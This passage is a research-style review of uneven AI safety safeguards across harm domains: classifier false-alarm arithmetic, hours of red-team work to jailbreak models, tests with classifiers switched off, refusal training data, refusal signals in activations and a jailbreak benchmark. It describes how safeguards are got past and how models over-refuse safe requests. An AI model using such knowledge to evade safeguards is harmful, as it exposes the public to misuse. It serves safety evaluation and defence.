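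All these rates pool chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions, so strength in one could hide weakness in another. None of them measures protection against cyberattacks. The lower cost still matters for other domains, because a company has a financial reason to build just one classifier when it adds nearly a quarter to the cost of running a model, but could afford several at a small fraction of that price.

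### Why biology came first

Several AI companies have policies that require them to add safeguards in a domain before releasing a model whose capabilities cross a risk threshold there. Anthropic developed its classifiers under its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI added safeguards in the order its models crossed these thresholds. It first treated a model as "High" capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent with a biology topic filter. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since, and for GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that check the model's activations for signs of cyber abuse.

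Classifiers may also help more against weapons that take many steps to make. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that an attacker using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of success at each step, which gives a 7.7% chance of completing the process. With classifiers, they assume that the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail the other 40%, and that partial detail lowers the chance of success to 50%. The average chance per step is then 77%, and the chance of completing all 50 is about 2 in a million.

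The model assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake, so the size of the drop is not reliable. But the reasoning suggests that the same classifier may protect some domains less than others. A cyberattack may need only one working exploit, in which case a classifier that lets through even a few harmful answers gives much less protection.

### Why cyber is harder to screen

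Suppose that out of every million requests, 50,000 concern computer security and 1,000 concern pathogens, and nearly all of them are legitimate. If each domain's classifier has a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the system wrongly blocks about 50 security requests and one pathogen request. The two counts would be roughly equal if the cyber classifier's rate fell to 0.002% or the biology classifier's rose to 5%.

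The difference also affects how far a company can trust an alarm. Suppose 10 requests in each domain are malicious and each classifier catches 9 of them. With 1 false alarm in biology and 50 in cyber, 90% of biology alarms are real, compared with only 15% of cyber alarms. A company that banned every account that triggered an alarm would mostly ban innocent users in cyber.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5, so that it could release the model for other uses while it refined the classifier. An invented example helps explain this approach, in which blocking every pathogen request would affect 0.1% of traffic, while blocking every security request would affect 5%. The actual biology block was more disruptive than the example suggests, because the classifier also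 caught everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

Few people have a legitimate reason to ask about radiological or nuclear weapons, so false alarms should be rare there too. Yet in the test by Timm and colleagues, Gemini's and Grok's systems blocked fewer than one in ten requests about them, so volume does not explain everything. The companies may have decided that their models add less to the danger in that domain, or may not have addressed it yet.

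In cyber, it is also hard to define what the classifier should block. Anthropic states in its policy for Fable 5 that "All security capabilities are dual use", meaning they can help both attackers and defenders. The policy has four categories of use, and the safeguards respond differently to each. IT Brief New Zealand lists the categories as prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use.

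Developers can move the lines between these categories. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept most of the same restrictions but let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. If a tester's requests include that kind of work, the model will answer more of them, and its cyber safeguards will seem weaker even if they are just as hard to break. A comparison between cyber and biology therefore has to use requests that the developer means to block.

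Anthropic offers approved users several levels of cyber access, but warns that the classifiers may still block work that a user has permission to do. OpenAI expected the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra to interfere with legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to security.

### What the newest safeguards cover

System cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, now mention cyber alongside biology. Anthropic's (2026) card for Fable 5 lists both as domains in which added safeguards block the model from performing tasks. As SC Media reported from the card, the cyber safeguards have the same two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues used for CBRN weapons. A first screen checks the model's activations, and a classifier then makes the final decision. Anthropic could reuse the design but needed new training data, including harmful cyber exchanges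 and attacks generated by automated systems.

When Fable 5's biology classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests sent to Opus 5 by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic found that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests. Timm and colleagues tested the older, broader classifier, so repeating the FAR.AI test would show whether the new one is as hard to get past.

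OpenAI says it protects against cyber misuse with trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection of malicious users. *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of known jailbreaks in biology, violence and cybersecurity, run with the production classifiers switched off. It cautions that OpenAI created the attacks to break earlier models, which makes those models look weak compared with Astra. Half of the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's results do not depend only on attacks like those it saw in training.

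Less evidence is available on Google and xAI. Google has discussed using linear probes to protect Gemini, but the blocking rates that Timm and colleagues measured are better evidence of which domains it screens. In a test of disguised biology hazards, the biology software company LatchBio found that xAI's Grok 4.6 model itself made most of the refusals. In the FAR.AI test, Grok 4.5's system had blocked most plain biology requests. xAI may have changed its safeguards between the two versions, or its filter may catch openly dangerous requests but miss disguised ones, leaving the model to refuse those.

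### Testing the model with its classifiers off

Testing versions of a model with different safeguards could show whether one layer provides all the protection, which a test of the finished product cannot. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a test. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, several versions of the same model with different safeguards. In one task, SecureBio asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders.

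| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Full production safeguards | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, after OpenAI's update | 100% |
| No classifiers and no biology safeguards in the model | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this task, even without classifiers. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, though it sometimes replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one before helping. SecureBio points out that the same help could still work for a harmful sequence. The danger was real, since the version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the task.

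SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem on October 30 and had an updated version a week later. OpenAI released the model on November 17. Someone testing only the production version would have recorded 100% before and after the update, and would not have known that almost all the protection came from the classifiers. This reliance matters if an attacker gets past the classifiers, or if OpenAI turns them off for a trusted customer whose account is later stolen.

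OpenAI knew which task had failed, and SecureBio checked the fix with the same task, so despite the update's perfect score, the model might still help with other dangerous biology work when the classifiers are off. SecureBio also used no jailbreaks, so the 100% figures do not measure how well the safeguards hold up under attack.

Coverage can also vary within biology. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. It also found that the best models, which combine trained refusals with classifiers, refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

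### Open classifiers on disguised biology tasks

Developers who can't build their own classifiers can download one. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six of these on 73 tasks from the company's benchmark BioSecBench-Refusal. Of the tasks, 33 concealed a biological hazard and 40 were routine research. LatchBio put each task's data files into the prompt, ran each classifier three times and took the majority verdict.

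Meta's Llama Guard 4 did best, flagging 25 of the 33 hazards (76%), but it also flagged 22 of the 40 routine tasks (55%). With so few tasks, that difference is only borderline evidence that it can distinguish hazards from routine tasks. Nemotron let through 88% of the routine tasks but flagged just 9% of the hazards.

Mistral's Shieldstral gives a score and lets the user choose the threshold, but no threshold would have fixed its performance. Even with a written biosecurity policy from LatchBio, it scored a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen routine task only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

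The classifiers seemed to react to alarming names. Five of the six flagged a project to control malaria, and four flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola. Llama Guard has a category that includes biological weapons, but in repeated runs it applied this label 34 times to routine research and only 3 times to real hazards. It caught most of the hazards under "Code Interpreter Abuse", probably because the prompts contained scripts and sequence files.

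A classifier may therefore list a threat category without being able to recognise the threat. But the test was hard, because most of these classifiers are general safety filters whose makers did not train them to find hazards in genetic data. They might do much better on a request that openly asks for a biological weapon. LatchBio also tested no cyber or chemistry tasks, so its results cannot show whether the same classifiers work better in other domains.

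### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute reports how many hours of expert work its team needed to get past whichever layers of safeguards it faced. Under the institute's strict standard, a universal jailbreak must extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute has found one for every system it has tested.

The UK AI Security Institute has seen the most progress in biology safeguards and much less in other domains. It compared two leading models released six months apart. It broke the first model's biology safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed more than 7 hours and a new attack to break the second's. The institute links such gains to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers. Davies reported 5 hours for harmful content in biology but 10 minutes for harmful content outside it, which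 is no better than the first model's result in biology.

More capable models do not seem to get this protection automatically. Across the models in a public attack competition, the institute found almost no relationship between scores on GPQA and resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit). It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them. This fits the history of the classifiers, which companies built first for the domain that worried them most.

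These times are rough because each comes from a single search, which a lucky guess can end early. If search times varied as much as the waiting times between random events, and had the same average in both domains, one search would take at least 30 times as long as the other about 6% of the time. Expert work is probably more predictable than that, and the FAR.AI results also point to stronger protection in biology, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

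The order of testing could also matter. A team that spends 5 hours on biology learns a lot about the model, and may then break its cyber safeguards in minutes with an attack it has already partly developed. Having a second team start with cyber would show how much of the difference in time comes from the order.

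## What safety training data covers

When a developer has no classifier for a domain, as seems to be the case for chemistry on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main defence is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A model learns to refuse from examples, so a training set with many requests about fraud and few about toxic chemicals could leave chemistry less protected. Experiments support only parts of this explanation for uneven safeguards.

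### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make the refusals in its training examples more likely. Harmful requests alone could teach the model to refuse everything, so developers usually add harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

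*L* = α · (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests).

Each loss rises as the model assigns lower probability to the desired answers, and α sets the balance between caution and helpfulness. The formula adds up the loss over all the harmful examples without separating them by domain, so if 900 concern fraud and 10 concern chemical weapons, fraud contributes 90 times as many terms.

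Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled. A refusal is labeled better if the request is harmful and worse if it is harmless. Each pair still covers only one request, so the mix of harm domains can be just as skewed.

Developers can also train a model on written policies. In Constitutional AI, as *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) summarises it, the model criticises and revises its own answers using a fixed list of principles. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about the relevant policy before it answers. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), each training prompt has a category label that selects a policy, and a teacher model reasons from that policy to an answer. The developer then deletes the policy text, so the new model has to learn the reasoning itself.

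A written rule could cover requests that nobody thought to include as examples, but someone still has to define the right categories. *STAR-1* (2025), a public training set of about 1,000 examples, has eight categories with one policy each.

### The imbalance SORRY-Bench found

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) measured how unevenly earlier safety datasets covered different harms. They merged the topics of ten datasets into one list and had GPT-4 sort every request into it. Four of the researchers then read the requests that fit none of the topics, and added or split topics until they agreed the list was complete, with 44 topics.

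The ten datasets over-represented system intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, and under-represented self-harm, crimes against animals and violations of personal privacy. They contained more than three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm.

To correct this, Xie and colleagues built a test with 10 requests per topic, or 440 in total. Many topics had too few usable requests, so they wrote new ones. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to earlier requests. They also reworded each request in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and other languages.

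These ten datasets were tests, so their imbalance does not show what data any model was trained on. System intrusion was over-represented in them, so if training data had the same imbalance, cyber should be one of the best-defended domains. But in most of the models Pal tested, cybercrime requests succeeded more often than CBRN requests.

Even with equal counts per category, a dataset's balance across domains depends on how the list divides up harm. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong et al., 2026) uses CatQA, a list of 11 categories with five subcategories each. Malware is a whole category and cybercrime is a subcategory elsewhere, so if all 55 subcategories had equal shares of the dataset, at least six shares would go to cyber and two to weapons. No subcategory is specifically about biological or chemical weapons.

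A balanced test can also be too small to compare topics. If a model answers 3 of the 10 requests on a topic, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

### What is known about the training sets themselves

Even public training sets often have no category counts. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a published set of 2,483 safety examples and first had to use a language model to label them by type of harm. Where labels exist, some categories are small. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts only 38 prompts about suicide and self-harm among 982 harmful test prompts in the public dataset Aegis 2.0. Some teams correct for this imbalance when they build a dataset. For example, *DT-Guard* (2026), which describes a safety classifier with 811,897 training examples, limited the share of the most common of its nine risk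 types.

A domain can also end up with few training examples by accident. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) built a training set by instructing a model to refuse harmful requests about politics and keeping only the answers that a classifier recognised as refusals. With one attempt per request, they lost 8,009 requests, or about 20%. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions cut the losses to 79. A team that skips the retries may lose its most useful examples, because a model most needs training on the requests it is least likely to refuse. If filtering removes a larger share of chemistry requests than fraud requests, the final mix will be skewed even if the original requests were balanced. The experiment covered only politics, so it doesn't show whether losses differ between domains.

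Leading companies keep their safety training data private, so outsiders sometimes infer its mix of examples from a model's behaviour. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3.1 refused none of the harmful tasks involving disinformation and copyright, and suggests that its safety training put too little emphasis on these areas. DeepSeek could also have decided that the model should help with such tasks, or the model could have failed to identify them as harmful.

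### Does refusal carry over between domains?

If a model that learns to refuse in one domain also refuses in others, thin coverage matters less. López-Ávila and colleagues tested this by training a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to refuse only one kind of request, manipulative political persuasion. In the version with the fewest unsafe answers, the results were:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
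|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe answers on three general safety benchmarks | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Safe requests refused in XSTest | 2% | 74% |

The model had mostly learned to refuse more, which is why the first two rows look like almost perfect transfer from politics to every other harm. The third row shows that it refused 185 of the 250 requests in XSTest, which are safe but have alarming wording, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

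Broader training data may allow a better trade-off between unsafe answers and over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues compare their results with ThinkSafe, an earlier method that trained the same model on many kinds of harm. ThinkSafe averages 5.6% unsafe answers across the three benchmarks and only 1.2% over-refusal on XSTest. The methods also differ in other ways, including training length, so the variety of harms may not explain the difference. More safety data alone does not seem to be enough, since *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) found that it made models "over safe".

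Harmless training examples from the same topic help a model distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones. López-Ávila and colleagues wrote pairs of political requests, one manipulative and one legitimate. Adding the legitimate ones to the training data cut refusals of new legitimate requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of manipulative ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. A domain's training data can therefore have too few harmful examples, so that the model may help attackers, or too few harmless ones, so that it may refuse honest users.

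Other experiments start with models that already refuse harmful requests. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that when two 7-billion-parameter models stopped refusing in one domain, they also refused less in some unrelated domains, such as bias. The effect was larger when the first domain was general safety than when it was cybersecurity. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that after harmful fine-tuning damaged a model's refusals, a single safety example could restore them to about their previous level.

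Both results suggest that refusals in different domains have something in common. But the models in the second study had learned to refuse before they were damaged. One example may be enough to restore that behavior without being enough to teach a model about a domain it has never seen.

Pham and colleagues varied the mix itself. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary examples, which tends to weaken refusals, and added a few safety examples to prevent this. They chose the safety examples either at random or in equal numbers from each harm category. A scoring model then rated the answers to harmful prompts from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful):

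| Safety examples added | Random choice | Balanced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Balance helped a little at 150 examples, but the number of examples mattered far more. This is only weak evidence against the thin-coverage explanation, because the random examples came from a collection that already included many kinds of harm and so may not have been very skewed. The scores are also averages over 14 categories, so they could hide a weak one.

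A direct test would be to train several copies of a model, each with a different domain missing from its safety data. The tester would then compare each copy's responses to harmful and harmless requests in its missing domain with those of a copy trained on all the safety data. None of these experiments does this for biology, chemistry or cyber.

### Learning the words instead of the hazard

Transfer could fail because a model learns to react to the wording of its training examples. Xue and colleagues tested this by removing only the harmful part of each training request. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused requests declined 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training on harmful requests alone, it declined all of them. When the training also included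 ordinary harmless examples, it declined 71%. That fell to 45% when the team rewrote the requests to be less like the originals.

So wording matters, but it does not explain everything. In another run with ordinary harmless examples, the Llama model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, even though they have little in common with burglary. When Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless rewrites, refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%.

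A model that relies on familiar wording might also miss a hazard described in unfamiliar words. Xue and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests, so they did not test this directly.

In *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) looked for a related error, in which a model refuses what is illegal or taboo instead of what is dangerous. In this weekend project, the small model Gemma 2 2B refused 25% to 50% of questions about growing psilocybin mushrooms, but none of the prompts close to real biological hazards. The small sample weakens this contrast, since each group had only three or four psilocybin questions and 25% can mean a single refusal. The hazard prompts also used vague category descriptions, and the model answered all of them evasively. When DeLeeuw used explicit requests instead, it refused 67%. Llama 3.2 1B did not show this error, refusing 91% of the original hazard prompts and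 none of the psilocybin questions.

### Specialist requests

In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested models with 3,000 requests that take specialist knowledge to understand, 500 in each of six scientific fields. They wrote the requests in technical language, using hazard-related terms from regulations. GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers on AdvBench, an older set of plainly worded requests, but gave harmful answers to 50.3% of the SoSBench requests without any jailbreak.

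Part of that gap may come from how it was measured. The two figures come from different judges, and Jiang and colleagues dropped requests that three smaller models never answered harmfully, which removed requests that are easy for models to refuse. Still, a model that has learned to refuse plain requests for dangerous help can clearly fail to refuse technical ones.

The August 2025 version of GPT-5 broke the policy on 10.8% of biology requests, 12.2% of chemistry requests and 41.8% of pharmacology requests. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models do worse in pharmacology because earlier benchmarks covered it less. But pharmacology had the highest violation rate in 24 of the 26 general-purpose models they tested, which came from seven developers. Private training data could explain this only if all seven developers had a similar gap, which might happen if they relied on the same public datasets.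 Another possible explanation is that pharmacology requests look more like ordinary medical questions.

### One refusal signal or several

Researchers can also examine a model's activations to see whether it handles all harms in the same way. One method takes the difference between the average activations for prompts the model refuses and the average for prompts it answers. This difference is called a direction. If a model had only one refusal signal, the directions for different kinds of refusal would be nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1, while unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.

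Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests and of questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions in the model's activations that corresponded to different kinds of refusal typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. However, the main results come from strong amplification, where most refusal rates are close to 100%, which could hide differences between directions. A finer analysis found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a topic or style.

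Park and colleagues isolated the part of each harm category's signal that was not common to all categories, then added it to three models' activations for harmless prompts. Adding this part for hate or adult content often made the models judge a harmless prompt as harmful. Adding it for malware had little or no such effect, which suggests that these models recognise malware as harmful mostly through the signal common to all categories.

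Recognising harm is also partly separate from refusing harmful requests. In Qwen, the part specific to hate raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1% of the time. For illegal activity, the figures were 5.1 points and 7.1%.

There is also evidence that models produce different kinds of harmful answers through a common mechanism. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) made a model less able to give harmful answers by disabling at most about 0.001% of its parameters. Disabling parameters they had identified using malware requests also reduced harmful answers about hate speech and physical harm.

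A model can tell harms apart even if it refuses them through a common mechanism. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* used the same activations to measure the general tendency to refuse and to identify ten harm categories. For each category, the method ranked a prompt from that category above one from outside it 89% to 97% of the time.

Together, these studies suggest that models use partly separate signals to recognise different harms, but a largely shared signal to decide whether to refuse. If so, refusal could carry over to a new domain whenever the model recognises a request as harmful, but could fail on specialist requests whose harm the model does not detect. This inference comes from models much smaller than the leading ones, and the studies did not directly compare biology, chemistry and cyber.

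In DeLeeuw's project, Gemma 2 2B answered most of 100 harmless biology prompts, yet features linked to refusal were active on 82 of them. DeLeeuw suggests that the features may detect biology rather than danger, but they may not be specific to biology either. The model answered 84 harmless, 76 dual-use and 33 hazardous prompts, and the project flagged active refusal features on 82, 76 and 33. If the flag applies only to answered prompts, as its name suggests, the features were active in almost every answer. The project had no prompts on other subjects, such as cooking, to check whether the features would be just as active there. DeLeeuw also acknowledges that many of the features seem to represent general technical vocabulary.

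### How much is general strictness?

Some models refuse more than others in every domain, so differences in coverage can explain less of the variation in refusals. By a rough estimate from the rates that Jiang and colleagues published for 26 models in six fields, differences between the models' averages account for about 84% of the variation, and differences between the fields' averages for 11%. The remaining 5% is model-by-domain interaction, where a model does better or worse in a field than the two averages predict. Little of this 5% is chance, because each rate is based on 500 requests.

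A gap in one company's training data would mainly affect that 5%, while a gap common to all companies would affect the 11%, as would any difference in how ambiguous the requests are. The 84% is partly due to the choice of models, whose average rates range from 11% to 88%. Comparing only the strictest models would increase the interaction's share. The data also include no cyber requests or jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence about gaps like those FAR.AI found.

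Particular models can differ widely even when the interaction is small. On chemistry requests, GPT-5 broke the policy less often (12.2%) than Claude 4 Sonnet in its reasoning mode (15.8%). But on pharmacology requests, GPT-5 broke it almost four times as often as Claude (41.8% compared with 11.2%).

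## MLCommons' test across eleven hazards

The SoSBench rates come only from plain requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to eight open-weight models twice, first as written and then disguised by known jailbreaks. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, sorts the requests into eleven harm domains, which it calls hazards.

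The rate of unsafe answers to plain requests ranged from 1.56% for Violent Crimes to 20.31% for Sexual Content. Under attack, the rates for all eleven hazards were between 14.78% and 22.66%. Attacks seem to make the safeguards more even by weakening the strongest ones most, but much of this pattern may come from the judge and the choice of requests.

The hazard categories are broader than the domains FAR.AI tested. Indiscriminate Weapons covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as explosives, so the benchmark can't detect a gap between biology and chemistry safeguards. Cyber has no category of its own.

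### How the test works

MLCommons chose the models by number of downloads, with at most one per company in each of two size classes. The three with no more than 31 billion parameters are Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B-A2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The five larger ones are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7.

Each hazard has 24 requests, called seeds. Eight models answered each seed, which gives 192 plain responses per hazard. The team then disguised the seeds with twelve jailbreaks from published sources, but left one jailbreak out of the results because of a problem with the judge.

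The judge, an ensemble of language models, scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales. Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and Enablement measures whether it gives information that would materially help someone carry it out. A response is unsafe if it scores 2 on either scale, except in Privacy and Sexual Content, where only Enablement counts.

This is a looser definition of success than FAR.AI's, which requires a response to contain at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. A response that approves of a weapons attack but contains nothing useful can count as unsafe. The 17.85% rate for Indiscriminate Weapons under attack may therefore include responses that would not help someone build a weapon.

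The benchmark's main measure is the Resilience Gap, which MLCommons' *jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* introduced in October 2025:

Resilience Gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate on plain requests.

The table gives the gap in percentage points. The last column shows the same change as an odds ratio, calculated from the published rates.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap | Odds ratio |
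|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 | 12.6 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 | 5.7 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | 11.59 | 2.6 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | 9.58 | 2.6 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 | 3.2 |
| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 | 1.8 |
| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | 8.29 | 1.9 |
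| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 | 1.3 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 | 1.2 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 | 1.2 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | 0.8 |
| All hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 | 1.8 |

### Why the hazards look alike under attack

Maple and colleagues explain the convergence by what an attack removes. Models refuse nearly all plain requests about violent crime, so an attack that stops them from recognising such a request has a lot of refusals to undo. They already answer a fifth of the plain Sexual Content requests unsafely, so an attack has fewer refusals to undo there. (It still has plenty, because 80% of the plain responses were safe. A lack of room can't explain why the rate fell.)

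The rates under attack also average many failed attacks with some successful ones. If each attack either switches off a model's refusals for every hazard or does nothing, and about a sixth of the combinations of model and attack succeed, the unsafe rate for every hazard will be near 17%. That would fit the evidence that refusals depend on a signal largely shared across hazards, as well as the differences between attacks. Two categories of attack drew unsafe answers 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, while four others drew them 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

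The differences between models are even larger. The three small models have an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger models must average slightly below zero for the average over all eight to be 7.57. The gaps in the table therefore mostly reflect the three small models. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, may look weaker than it is because the team used it to generate the prompts for one attack and to tune the attacks' settings. The team noticed this overlap only after running the test.

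Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may not have understood the disguised requests, that the judge may not have understood the answers, or that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused for that reason.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is still easy to break despite these results. FAR.AI's attacks on it succeeded at least 98% of the time in May 2026. MLCommons averages results over a fixed set of known attacks, most of them weak, whereas a real attacker would keep trying attacks until one worked and then reuse it.

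### Percentage points or odds

The odds of an unsafe answer are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one. For Child Sexual Exploitation, the odds are 5.21/94.79, or 0.055, without an attack and 14.78/85.22, or 0.173, under attack. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of about 3.2. The same calculation for Non-Violent Crimes gives about 2.6.

Non-Violent Crimes degrades more in percentage points, by 11.59 to 9.57, but Child Sexual Exploitation degrades more by odds ratio. Neither ordering is reliable, because the plain rates are based on 17 and 10 unsafe responses out of 192, and chance could easily account for a difference of seven.

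Percentage points better show how many extra unsafe answers the attacks produce, which is about 12 per 100 requests in Non-Violent Crimes and 10 in Child Sexual Exploitation. The odds ratio better shows how much an attack weakens a safeguard relative to its initial strength. By that measure, an increase in the unsafe-answer rate from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds.

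The odds ratio is unstable when the starting rate is very low. The 1.56% rate for Violent Crimes is 3 unsafe responses out of 192. Three more would halve the odds ratio, from 12.6 to 6.2, but would reduce the gap only from 15.1 to 13.5 points. A 95% interval for the plain rate runs from about 0.3% to 4.5%, so the odds ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 60. Even that range is too narrow, because it treats the 192 responses as independent when they come from only 24 seeds.

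An attacker cares only about the rate under attack. By that measure, Violent Crimes is the third-safest of the eleven hazards, despite having the largest Resilience Gap. Intellectual Property is the least safe, though its gap is only slightly above average. A developer who used the gap to decide where to strengthen a model would therefore start with Violent Crimes, even though eight other hazards are less safe under attack.

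### How MLCommons chose the seeds

The seeds come from about 12,000 public practice prompts for *AILuminate* (2025), the consortium's general safety benchmark. Maple and colleagues sent these prompts to 12 models and kept only those for which the judge found at least two responses unsafe. They then ranked these by how many models had responded safely. Two reviewers picked 24 seeds from the top 75 in each hazard, favouring short, direct requests that would be easy to disguise.

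The aim was to find hazardous requests that most models refuse, so that an attack would have refusals to overcome. The procedure works well for comparing the same seeds with and without an attack. It is less suitable for comparing hazards, because it removes requests that every model refuses and ranks those that most models answer last. If every model refuses the same 95% of weapons requests, the seeds all come from the other 5%. In a hazard where models answer most requests, the seeds are the ones they are most likely to refuse. Both effects bring the rates without an attack closer together, so hazards may differ more on typical requests than they do in the table.

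The plain rate for Violent Crimes also looks low given the screening rule. Every seed had drawn answers judged unsafe from at least two of the 12 screening models, or 17%, yet the eight tested models gave unsafe answers only 1.56% of the time. The tested models may be stricter than the screening models, and the judge may also have let harmless cases through the screen.

That could easily happen. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses and all 12 models answer a prompt safely, the chance of at least two false alarms is roughly 12%. If each of AILuminate's twelve hazards has 1,000 practice prompts, nearly 120 could pass the screen by mistake in a hazard where models never fail. These prompts would also rank near the top, because most responses to them would be judged safe. The team ran the plain requests again for the main test, so chance errors in the screening do not directly distort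 the Resilience Gap, but they do affect which requests represent the hazard.

The practice prompts are public, so developers may also have trained models on them. This training could teach a model to refuse the plain wording without helping it recognise the disguised version, which would make the gap look larger. MLCommons plans to take future seeds from its private prompt set.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

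A tester who knows how often the judge errs can rearrange the earlier formula for the measured rate to recover the true one:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The detection rate is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to adjust rates measured with imperfect medical tests. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 5.3% of a group of pregnant women. The test catches 94.1% of infections and gives a false alarm for 3.1% of uninfected people, so the corrected rate is (5.3 − 3.1)/(94.1 − 3.1), or 2.4%, and more than half of the positive results were probably false alarms.

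Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the same correction to language models used as judges. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set of responses that people have also labelled.

MLCommons had such a set, with 859 attacked responses. On these, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Its detection rate was therefore 83.6%, and correcting the overall attacked rate gives

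(18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9) = −42%.

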